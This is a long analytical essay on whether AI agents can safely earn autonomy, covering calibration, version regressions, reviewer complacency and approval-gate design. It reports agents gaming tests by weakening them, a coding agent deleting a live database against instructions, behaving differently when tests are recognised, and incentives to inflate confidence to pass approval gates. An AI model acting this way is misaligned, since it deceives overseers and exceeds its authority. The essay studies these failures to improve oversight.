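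Calibration improved clearly in recent models, although all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved less. On GAIA, most agents' confidence helped somewhat to identify failures, but newer models were no better at this than older ones, and some were worse. On τ-bench, newer models improved, but accepting only the most confident answers worked no better than accepting answers at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

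All of this used the agents' own confidence ratings, which are usually the only measure of confidence available to customers of commercial models. It also doesn't cover agents that overstate their confidence to win approval. A team could instead compare several runs and send disagreements to a person, but this would miss errors that every run shares, as Malik's votes among model calls do.

### Has reliability really improved so little?

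Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents from all three companies had similar scores.

The overall score partly reflects how the researchers built it, as an average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Two of the three robustness metrics were close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. The order and mix of actions, together with costs, make up two-thirds of the consistency score, so an agent that always succeeded but took different routes would lose points. An auditor may care about that, but someone who only wants the refund to be correct probably doesn't. The researchers also used only one set of agent software for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that other software could give quite different results.

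Safety, which the overall score leaves out, improved noticeably. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. However, GPT-4o judged the results, and it can make mistakes.

Rising accuracy could eventually make agents reliable without separate work on reliability, since an agent that is always right is also consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that possibility, but think that autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before it stopped mattering how they fail. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't believe this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

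That seems a reasonable guess, although they present it as an expectation rather than a finding. Their threshold is also too general to use for a particular job. The break-even error rates in the previous section ranged from 1% to 0.001%, depending on the cost of a mistake, so some work needs far less than 99.9%.

### Eight jobs in a row

An agent that does a job correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of doing it correctly eight times in a row (0.9^8), if the runs are independent. Repeatability changes this calculation in only one situation.

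Suppose a repeatable agent handles 90% of a team's jobs correctly. If the team picks one job at random and runs it eight times without changing anything, the chance of eight successes is 90%, because all eight runs give the same result. If the team picks eight different jobs at random, the chance of eight successes is again 43%. Most engineering work is like the second case. A team might upgrade eight libraries in a month, but it has no reason to upgrade the same one eight times from the same starting code.

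Real agents fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview, the agent from the first section, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 15.5% on all five attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been 0.5% (0.344^5). It was higher because some tasks were much easier for the agent than others. If the agent had been perfectly repeatable, the second figure would have more than doubled to 34.4%, but the agent would not have solved any more tasks on a first attempt.

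### Seventy steps in one job

Errors also accumulate within a job, as in the earlier example of 20 decisions. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 70 independent steps right, it finishes without an error only about 49% of the time (0.99^70). To finish 99% of such jobs without an error, it could make only about one error in 7,000 steps.

Steps are rarely independent, though. An agent that misreads a request at the start may get nearly everything after it wrong. This makes the bad run worse, but it can also leave more of the other runs clean. In the extreme case, an agent gets every step wrong in one run out of 100 and none in the rest. It is still right on 99% of steps, and 99% of its runs are clean, compared with 49% if the errors were independent.

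Long jobs can also go worse than the simple calculation suggests if the agent becomes less accurate as it works. If its accuracy is 99% per step for the first 35 steps and 97% for the next 35, only 24% of runs are free of errors. Princeton CITP lists how errors build up over long sessions as a research priority, because current evaluations mostly measure individual tasks.

An error in one step also doesn't have to ruin the job. A programmer who mistypes a variable name sees an error message and corrects it, and agents often do the same. The table shows how often a job ends with no uncorrected errors if each step has an independent 1% chance of error and the agent immediately repairs some of those errors.

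| Share of errors repaired | Success over 70 steps | Success over 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 93% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can do jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Even a fairly error-prone agent can be useful for long jobs if it catches its mistakes.

But an agent has to notice its mistakes before it can correct them. It gets an error from the compiler when it misspells a name, but no error when it migrates the wrong group of customers. Rabanser and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since the agents they tested handled faulty tools well but were poor at telling which of their own answers were wrong. Deterministic checks around the model help by turning some silent mistakes into errors that the agent can see.

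### Which complaints repeatable inference answers

Repeatable inference is most useful after something has gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If engineers have the model's exact inputs, including everything its tools returned, they can replay such a run on a copy of the database. They can then remove a misleading log message, for example, and see whether the agent still deletes the data. An ordinary log would show what the agent did, but engineers would need many repeated runs to average out the variation in this kind of experiment.

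Determinism also helps auditors, who can feed the recorded inputs to the same version of the model and check that it produces the recorded outputs, much as outsiders check a published program by rebuilding it. A match would show that nobody had altered the recorded outputs, but not that the model's decisions were sensible.

Determinism helps less with testing. If the model and the test environment are both repeatable, a test of the agent stops being flaky, and a new failure means something has changed. But suppose an engineer adds a sentence to the agent's instructions to fix a bug, and the test passes. The new sentence changes the input to every later step, so the agent may have taken a different route for reasons unrelated to the bug. The engineer still needs to try the fix on many variations of the task, just as with a random agent.

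Rehearsing a change on a copy of a live system has the same weakness. The live system will return different timestamps, machine names and error messages, so even a perfectly repeatable agent may take different steps there.

Nobody knows which job an agent will get wrong next. This is the complaint that matters most for autonomy, and repeatable inference does almost nothing to address it. A team deciding whether to let an agent merge library upgrades without review needs to know how often it will break something next month. Those upgrades will involve new versions and new code, so the team can't replay them in advance and has to judge from the agent's record on earlier ones.

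## Whether a past record describes the agent that will act next

A track record comes from one version of an agent, doing one mix of tasks, under one way of scoring them. Progressive autonomy relies on the next action being similar enough for the record to predict it. The record can predict poorly if the vendor changes the agent, engineers give it harder work, or the scoring counted bad work as good. It is also weak evidence where it is based on the agent's own statements of confidence.

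### When the agent changes

A new model usually scores better on average than the one it replaces, but it gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls such a case a *negative flip* and compares older and newer versions of small open models at temperature zero. One programming problem asks how many collisions occur when n cars drive each way and every car hits every oncoming car. Qwen2.5 correctly answered n × n. Its successor, Qwen3, answered n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs among n cars. In the problem set that includes this one, the older models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each newer model got 10 to 17 of those wrong, or at least 8%.

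Commercial models regress too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5 made 4.8% of the previously correct judgments wrong with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The same update can therefore be more than twice as damaging for one team as for another that uses a different prompt.

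These rates are high compared with the error rates agents need for promotion. Suppose an agent gets 99% of library upgrades right, and a new model gets 4.8% of those wrong. Even if the new model fixes every old mistake, the error rate rises from 1% to almost 5%. Flips are probably rarer in work the old agent nearly always got right, since much of it will be easy for any model. But Sheng and Lu found that the old model's uncertainty only partly explained which answers flipped.

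Coding agents show the same unevenness. *TensorBench* (2026) found that the share of an agent's changes that broke at least one existing test was 28.1% for Codex 5.3, 36.7% for Codex 5.4 and 23.6% for Codex 5.5, although each version solved more tasks than the last. A team that moved from 5.3 to 5.4 because it solved more tasks would have had existing tests break more often.

An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a drop in quality that users reported in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on April 7. On March 26 it made a caching change that contained a bug, which it fixed on April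 10. On April 16 it instructed the model to be less wordy, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the model's code worse. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic's testing gave little warning of the problems in Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had found that reducing reasoning made results only slightly worse on most tasks. Anthropic's evaluations also failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. A team that logged only the model's name would have had no reason to doubt a record it collected in February.

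### Evidence that counts for one configuration

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that evidence should justify autonomy only while it is valid and applicable. Evidence is *valid* if it is authentic and has not expired, and *applicable* if the agent and its surroundings still meet the conditions under which the evidence was collected. If a team evaluates an agent in March, sets the result to expire after six months, and replaces the model in May, the result is still valid but may no longer apply.

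To put this into practice, software keeps a dependency graph that links each piece of evidence to the model, prompt, tools and conditions that produced it, to the claims it supports, and to the permissions those claims justify. When something changes, the software rechecks only the evidence connected to it and recalculates the agent's permissions, up to a ceiling that a person has set. Each new set of permissions gets a number. If an action was approved under set 41 but is still queued when set 42 takes effect, the software does not carry it out without a new decision.

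Shajari describes several ways to treat an agent that has changed. A team can send it back to a sandbox or to human approval until there is new evidence. It can let the agent keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, so that a new email tool, for instance, needn't affect its authority to upgrade libraries. Or it can leave the permissions alone if the original evidence explicitly covered that kind of change. The same choices arise when an agent changes itself by saving memories or writing new skills as it works.

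Shajari tested the idea on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. Replacing the model reduced the agent's permissions, while changing a dashboard's theme didn't affect them. These tests showed only that the software followed its own rules, not whether the rules made good decisions, and they didn't cover promotion or agents that learn. The scheme also requires somebody to notice a change and to have recorded what depends on it. Shajari leaves detecting unknown changes as an open problem, and that was the difficult part for Claude Code's customers.

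### A full reset or partial credit

The simplest response to a new model is to reset the agent's record to zero. This is cautious, but it can make promotion impossible. If a team requires 300 clean upgrades and its agent does 20 a week, the agent needs 15 weeks. With a new model every 12 weeks, it would never reach 300. The team could refuse the updates, but it would then be using an older and probably weaker model.

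The alternative is to give the old record some weight and test the new agent on past work. The team saves each task with its starting code and the result it eventually accepted, then runs the new agent on those tasks in an isolated environment. If each of 300 saved upgrades takes ten minutes, 50 machines can finish them in an hour. Agents are easier to assess than people in this respect, because a company can't have a new employee redo a predecessor's last 300 jobs in an hour.

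The team should compare individual results as well as totals. Suppose the old and new agents each get 294 of the 300 upgrades right, but three of the new agent's six failures are on upgrades the old agent got right. The error rate is the same, but nobody expects those three failures. If engineers had been handling the six upgrades the old agent got wrong, they would miss the three new failures and keep doing three upgrades that the new agent gets right.

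A team has to judge how much the old record should count. It might count ten old successes as one new one, restore the agent's level if the replay goes well, and review its first 50 live actions. No theory gives the ratio of ten to one, but a replay with very few flips is a reason to give old successes more weight.

A replay checks only the requirements that somebody wrote down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) studied updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that 22.9% of the cases it measured got worse. Requirements left out of the prompt were almost twice as likely to suffer a large drop as those included in it. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim when the prompt didn't include that requirement. In engineering, an agent might always explain odd workarounds in comments without being asked, and no test would fail if the next version stopped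 doing so.

The team can also keep the old model running and send it the cases where the new one looks likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this as a proof of concept, but none of the warning signs they tested worked best for every kind of task and every update. Several also require access to a model's internals, which commercial vendors don't provide.

Supporters of earned autonomy therefore have a good answer for changes that a team makes itself or hears about in advance, at least where mistakes do little harm. For actions where a mistake could do serious harm, a full reset seems safer, and it gives up less than it might appear to because the agent probably had not earned much autonomy there anyway. Unannounced changes are harder to handle. Running a small set of saved tasks every day would catch some of them, but Anthropic's experience suggests that even the vendor's own tests can miss a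 decline that users notice.

### When the work changes

An agent that hasn't changed can still do worse if it gets different work. Suppose it succeeds on 99.5% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, and 10% of its tasks are hard. Its overall error rate is 2.45%. The team gives it more autonomy because of this record, and engineers start handing it jobs they used to keep for themselves. Once half of its tasks are hard, the error rate is 10.25%, more than four times as high.

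This can happen too slowly to notice. If the share of hard tasks grows by two percentage points a month, it takes 20 months to go from 10% to 50%, and the error rate rises by about 0.4 points a month. For an agent that does 100 tasks a month, that is less than half a mistake more than the month before, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation.

Automation elsewhere in the system can have the same effect. In Malik's follow-up study of the Azure network, fixed procedures gradually took over recurring incidents. This left the agent with the unfamiliar ones, so its error rate could rise even as the whole system improved.

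Tasks with the same label can also involve very different work. For many libraries, a "dependency update" means changing one version number, but other updates require changes to how the code behaves. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tested nine combinations of agent and model on sequences of package upgrades, each of which moved the code from one release to the next. On average, the agents achieved only 44.8% of the required behaviors, even after a round of fixing. A record of 500 clean version bumps is little evidence that an agent can handle upgrades like these.

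The length of a job matters as well. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of up to 20 coding requests. Regressions, in which the agent broke something that had worked before, accounted for 48% of the first failures in a chain. They accounted for 23% of later failures, and unverified assumptions (22%) and missed requirements (21%) were almost as common. Language models assigned these labels, so the percentages are only indicative. But they suggest that a record of short, separate jobs would give a poor picture of how an agent fails on a long one. In one count, tests of the existing behavior failed in 1,251 of the 1,329 regressions, so a team with good tests could catch most regressions.

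The earned-autonomy reply is to record the conditions of each task and compare only tasks done under similar conditions. In Shajari's trading test, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 while the market was normal. When the market moved outside the conditions of the earlier evaluation, the software limited the agent to proposing practice orders of at most $1,000, though neither the agent nor the evidence had changed. It restored the old permissions when the market recovered. Similarly, a team could decide that a record of draining routers at 3 a.m. doesn't apply during the evening peak.

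Weber and Taneja also recommend that the team find out why scores have moved. If the expert whose work the agent imitates has changed methods, the agent needs new examples. If the agent has regressed, the team rolls it back and reviews more of its work. If the standard has shifted, the team revises its scoring and marks the old outputs again. They don't list a change in the tasks as a cause, although their own pilot tested one. Their separate scores for each quality do help reveal such a change, since on the new topic the score for staying within proper limits fell to 0.870 while the average barely moved.

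All this works fairly well when engineers can measure the differences between tasks beforehand, such as the time of day, the number of files involved, or whether an update is a major release, but much less well when the difficulty only becomes clear halfway through the job. Dividing tasks more finely also leaves fewer tasks in each record.

### When the score is wrong

An agent can score well without doing the task properly, for instance by weakening a test instead of repairing the code. The research organization METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counts cheating. A team that chose an autonomy level from the higher figure could badly overestimate what the agent can do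 without cheating.

Gaming does more damage when a team uses scores to choose between agents. Suppose version A completes 92% of its tasks correctly and never games the checks, so it scores 92%. Version B completes 88% correctly and gets a false pass on half of the rest, so it scores 94%. The team picks B. The more versions the team compares, the more likely it is that the winner ranked first partly because of false passes.

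Looking for this behavior needn't be expensive. *TensorBench* used two language models to inspect each of 1,393 runs for signs of it, at a total cost of about $650, or 47 cents a run. A model acting as judge can miss things, and its mistakes may resemble the agent's if the two had similar training.

A related problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that its current task is a test. If an agent behaves better in tests that it recognizes, its results in those tests don't show how it will behave in real work. This weakens the case for rehearsing rare and severe actions in simulation, because an agent may easily recognize a simulated company that has too few employees and unusually tidy databases.

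This problem is less likely to affect a record of real work, but it still can. Before promotion, an agent's instructions may include a statement that a person will approve each action. The team removes that statement when it promotes the agent, so the agent's input changes just as the team starts to rely on the old record. The agent's behavior may then change too, with or without deliberate deception.

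Teams that use earned autonomy can respond by judging outcomes on live work, keeping some tests where the agent can't access them, and auditing a random, unannounced share of its actions after promotion. If the audited error rate matches the rate from the approval stage, the earlier record probably still describes the agent. These checks should deal with frequent, ordinary gaming. They protect much less against an agent that behaves normally in nearly all cases but does something harmful in a rare one, because a random audit would probably miss that case.

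### When the agent vouches for itself

Some teams let an agent act alone when it reports high confidence and make it ask when it doesn't. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that this arrangement can reward false confidence. They suppose that the agent's training rewards two things, accurate statements of confidence and useful work done without asking. The payoff for an action is:

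V = w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R

Here p is the true chance that the action succeeds, and r is the confidence the agent reports. S(r, p) scores how accurate the report is. The function q(r) is the chance that the team's gate approves the action at that confidence, and R is the reward for doing the task. The weights w_C and w_A set how much calibration and autonomy count. If the gate rejects the action, the second term is zero.

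Without that second term, honest reporting is the best strategy. Under the Brier score, reporting r when the true chance is p increases the average penalty by (r − p)² compared with reporting p. The gate adds a reward that depends on the report.

If an agent has a 0.7 chance of upgrading a library correctly and a gate approves any report of 0.8 or above, an honest report of 0.7 brings no calibration penalty but also no autonomy reward. A report of 0.8 brings a penalty of 0.01 × w_C, since (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, and a reward of w_A × R. If R is 1, overstating benefits the agent unless the calibration weight is at least 100 times the autonomy weight. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

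| True chance of success | Bar for approval | Cost of overstating, times w_C | How many times w_A the calibration weight must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.0016 | 625 |

The last row is the most worrying for engineers. An agent that fails five times as often as the team allows receives almost no penalty for hiding it, because the Brier score depends on the difference between 0.95 and 0.99, not on the ratio between the failure rates. A logarithmic score would make the penalty about 26 times as large (0.041), but wouldn't remove the incentive to overstate.

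A gradual gate doesn't remove the incentive to overstate confidence either. Suppose the chance of approval rises by two percentage points for each percentage point of reported confidence, and autonomy counts a tenth as much as calibration. The best report is then the true chance plus w_A × R × slope / (2 × w_C). If the true chance is 0.7, the best report is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

The trilemma is that an agent can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous all at once if some of its best actions fall below the gate's threshold for approval. It can choose the best action, report its confidence honestly and sometimes be refused approval. It can choose the best action and inflate its confidence. Or it can report honestly and always get approval by choosing safer, less useful actions, such as upgrading to a minor release when the team needed the major one. Lovén and colleagues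 present this as a description of what training rewards, so it doesn't assume that an agent consciously decides to lie.

A team that knows the weights can sometimes correct for the inflation by raising the bar. Suppose it wants to approve only actions with a true chance of at least 0.8, R is 1, and w_A is a hundredth of w_C. It should set the bar at 0.9. An agent with a true chance of 0.8 would have to overstate by 0.1, and the gain from approval just covers the penalty. An agent at 0.7 would have to overstate by 0.2, and the penalty would be four times the gain. The gate then separates good actions from bad ones even though many of the reports are false. But if w_A is more than a twenty-fifth of w_C, even a bar of 1.0 lets some bad actions through. Teams that buy a model from a vendor are also unlikely to know the weights, if its training used any like these.

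Checking past reports against outcomes may not expose the problem, because an agent that always reports the same confidence can still be calibrated on average. If half of its tasks have a 0.95 chance of success and the other half 0.7, a constant report of 0.825 matches the average success rate, but it also puts the tasks with a 0.7 chance above the gate's 0.8 threshold.

### An experiment on rewarded confidence

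Lovén and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with 100 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They generated 160 answers to each question and calculated each answer's confidence from the model's token probabilities. They had earlier tried using confidence reports that the model wrote in words, but these were unusable. Software then took up to 32 answers at a time and selected the one with the highest payoff. They tested 540 combinations of the number of answers, the weight on autonomy, the bar and the random seed.

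With no reward for autonomy, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the calibration error compared with taking a single answer. With autonomy weighted four times as heavily as calibration, the error was 41% higher than with no autonomy reward. The selected answers' confidences also clustered just above the confidence threshold. On questions that the model usually couldn't answer with 70% reliability, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 when the threshold was 0.7, compared with 19% without selection. Two other small open models showed the same overall pattern.

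The experiment confirms that the payoff favors inflated confidence among answers that real models produce. It doesn't show that commercial agents inflate their confidence for this reason, because nobody trained the model on the payoff. The software applied the formula directly, using the correct answers. Lovén and colleagues note that common training methods don't score calibration, and they attribute today's overconfidence to human raters' preference for answers that sound sure. Still, a team could accidentally select for confidence in the same way if it tried 32 prompts and kept the one under which the most actions cleared the gate.

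### Two remedies, and what they cost

The first remedy is *commitment*. The team decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone. Everything else goes to a person or a more capable system, as does any permitted action whose true chance of success is below the bar. The work still gets done if whoever receives it is competent. But the agent still has a reason to overstate its chances on the permitted actions, so Lovén and colleagues have to assume that something enforces honest reports. They don't rely on detecting overstatements, because one half as large takes about four times as many observations to detect.

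*Role separation* instead removes the reason to overstate confidence by having a second model, the critic, supply the confidence figure. Its developers reward it only for accuracy, never for getting an action approved. The critic needs as much information as the agent has about the chance of success, which is hard to achieve if the agent has spent an hour reading code that the critic hasn't seen. Even a slightly inaccurate critic will approve some actions just below the approval threshold. In the basic version, the agent doesn't take actions that the critic blocks.

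Both remedies give up autonomy on the tasks below the bar, so neither escapes the trilemma. Lovén and colleagues prove that both remedies work under these assumptions but haven't tried either with a real agent.

Supporters of earned autonomy can reply that they never proposed taking an agent's word for anything. This is a strong reply about promotion, because in Weber and Taneja's scheme the agent can't promote itself, and the evidence is how often people correct its work. The reply is weaker for decisions after promotion, because an agent in the approver role contacts an engineer only when it judges that it is stuck or that an action is consequential. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer service tests, most models' confidence was a poor guide to failure, even though no gate rewarded overstating it. Ordinary code can instead make part of the decision about when to contact an engineer. For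 example, a team could send every upgrade that touches more than five files to an engineer, whatever confidence the agent reports.

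## Whether engineers' approvals are good evidence of reliability

Promotion rules such as the Digital Apprentice's formula count how often people correct an agent and treat every uncorrected output as a success. But an engineer may approve a change because it is right, because it looks right, or because they are tired after reviewing many others, and the log is the same in all three cases. The correction rate therefore depends both on how often the agent makes mistakes and on how often reviewers catch them. To judge the agent alone, a team has to know what share of its mistakes reviewers would have caught.

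### Why people check too little, and sometimes too much

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, so a busy engineer can distrust an agent and still rely on it.

Lee and See argue that calibrated trust also needs good *resolution*, meaning that it changes when the system's reliability changes. As with agents' confidence ratings, the average can be right even when individual judgments are poor. An engineer who approves 95% of the changes from an agent that is right 95% of the time may still be rejecting good changes and approving bad ones.

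People also tend to stop checking automation when it usually works. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on this and found that it happens mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

In the best-known of these experiments, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers steered a simulated airplane and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults it missed. They caught 33% of them when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. An engineer who approves a dependable agent's requests while writing other code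 is in much the same position as the volunteers whose system had constant reliability.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If code review works in a similar way, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves.

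People can also trust an algorithm too little. In five experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and choose whether to bet on an algorithm or a human. People who had watched the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human, because they had also seen its mistakes.

The same researchers found in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they have some control over its forecasts. They asked volunteers to predict students' test scores and offered them a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76% if they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% if they could change ten of the 20 forecasts. In a second experiment, letting volunteers adjust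 forecasts by up to two percentiles raised the share from 47% to 68%. The model was equally accurate in every case. Engineers may therefore be more willing to accept the same agent if its interface lets them edit its work, rather than only accept or reject it.

GitLab's *Building trust in agentic tools* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 13 users of software agents. Their trust grew through many small interactions, and a single significant failure could erase weeks of it. GitLab groups the trust-building interactions into four kinds: safeguards such as confirmation and rollback, visible progress and explanations, memory of the user's preferences, and anticipation of the user's needs. None of these directly measures whether the work is correct. An agent that remembers how an engineer likes code formatted is pleasant to use, but that is hardly evidence that it can migrate a database.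 The study is also small, and GitLab sells such agents.

### What developers say and what they check

Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46% of developers surveyed distrusted the accuracy of AI tools' output, up from 31% a year earlier. ADTmag (2026) gives two figures for the share who trusted it, 33% from the survey itself and 29% from Stack Overflow's own analysis. Only 3% trusted it highly.

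Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of the respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and that 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. The answer options differed from those in 2025, so these figures don't show whether trust rose or fell. The 30,903 respondents were volunteers whom Stack Overflow reached largely through its own site and mailing list.

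DORA, Google Cloud's research program on software delivery, found slightly less distrust in 2025. About 24% of its respondents trusted AI output a lot or a great deal, and 30% trusted it a little or not at all. About 90% used AI at work, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026).

Most developers also say they keep agents under supervision. In an April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from changing systems without approval.

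TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive, who calls this skepticism a "critical safeguard". But skepticism is a safeguard only if it leads people to check the code. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. These answers don't quite contradict each other, since someone can reasonably skip the check on a throwaway script, but they show that asking developers whether they trust AI-generated code doesn't measure how carefully they check it.

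The reviewer's experience probably matters too. In JetBrains' 2026 survey of 28,945 developers, 60% of those with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). A junior engineer who believes the agent is the better programmer has less reason to object to its work, so teams with different levels of experience could record different correction rates for the same agent.

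### What 1,053 testers approved

Claude Code used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so it may reflect a change in behavior or only in what the company counted.

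Users who approve 97% of requests may still be reviewing them carefully. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Testing how closely people look requires showing them a request they ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command while working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

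The other 86.4% approved it, which isn't far below the 97% of requests that users approve in ordinary work. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people were only about 1.1 times as likely to approve an ordinary request as a dangerous one (0.97 / 0.864). If so, an approval is very weak evidence that a request is safe.

The testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, with the refusal rate falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

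Working engineers may be more attentive than these results suggest. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, and the study supported a product decision that Anthropic wanted to make, which was to replace most permission requests with an automatic check. But even if engineers on real projects caught three times as many such commands, they would still miss more than half.

Users pushed back more on larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may think harder about a plan than about a single command. But a user can reject a plan because it is wrong, because they prefer another approach, or because it made them realize they had asked for the wrong thing. Only the first reason counts against the agent, so a correction rate can overstate its errors as well as understate them.

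### More auto-approval and more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how Claude Code users' behavior changes with experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, as Blockchain News reports.

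This could reflect better calibration. Experienced users may have learned that it is better to watch the agent's overall direction and step in when something looks wrong than to spend attention approving each command. Anthropic favors this reading and describes the gradual rise in auto-approval as an accumulation of trust. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less often.

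But part of the increase probably comes from how auto-approval works. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while users who auto-approve can only interrupt it. The 5% and 9% leave out refusals, so new users may have intervened just as often by refusing requests. Longer unattended runs also give an agent more time to go off course. Anthropic points out that some users may be changing a default they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions are also presumably those for whom the agent worked well from the start.

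Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions seem appropriate when the agent is doing better, but these figures don't show whether the staff also became less watchful.

To settle the question, Anthropic would need to compare the share of the agent's mistakes that new and experienced users stop. If experienced users stop a larger share while approving fewer actions one by one, they are better calibrated. The planted command came close to testing this, but Anthropic reported the results by session length, not by how long people had used the agent. It seems most likely that experienced users check each action less carefully and pay somewhat more attention to where the work is heading.

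That may be a sensible way to work, but it makes the correction rate harder to measure. Auto-approved actions had no reviewer, so a team shouldn't log them as accepted. Suppose reviewers correct 5% of the actions they see, and 40% of actions now skip review. If the team divides corrections by all actions, the rate drops to 3% (0.6 × 5%), although neither the agent nor the reviewers have changed.

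### How missed errors lower the correction rate

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its outputs, and its reviewers catch 30% of the mistakes and never correct anything that was right. The team will give the agent more autonomy if reviewers correct no more than 5% of its outputs. In 1,000 outputs, reviewers catch 30 of the 100 mistakes, so the correction rate is 3%. The agent qualifies even though its error rate is twice what the team meant to allow.

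The correction rate is the true error rate multiplied by the *catch rate*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. The table shows how a 5% bar works at different catch rates.

| Catch rate | Corrections recorded for an agent that errs 10% of the time | Does it pass a 5% bar? | Highest true error rate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | No | 5.6% |
| 60% | 6% | No | 8.3% |
| 30% | 3% | Yes | 16.7% |
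| 10% | 1% | Yes | 50% |

In the example, reviewers approved 970 outputs, and 70 of those were wrong. An approved output therefore has a 7.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for all outputs, so approval gives only limited assurance. After promotion, the 30 errors that reviewers caught would also get through, raising the total from 70 to 100.

Missed errors also make a record without corrections weaker evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, after 300 outputs without a correction, the upper bound on the rate of caught errors is about 1%. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, the rate of all errors could be as high as 3.3%, and the team would need 1,000 outputs without a correction to lower that bound to 1%. A running score such as Schachter's has the same problem, because it counts each missed error as a success.

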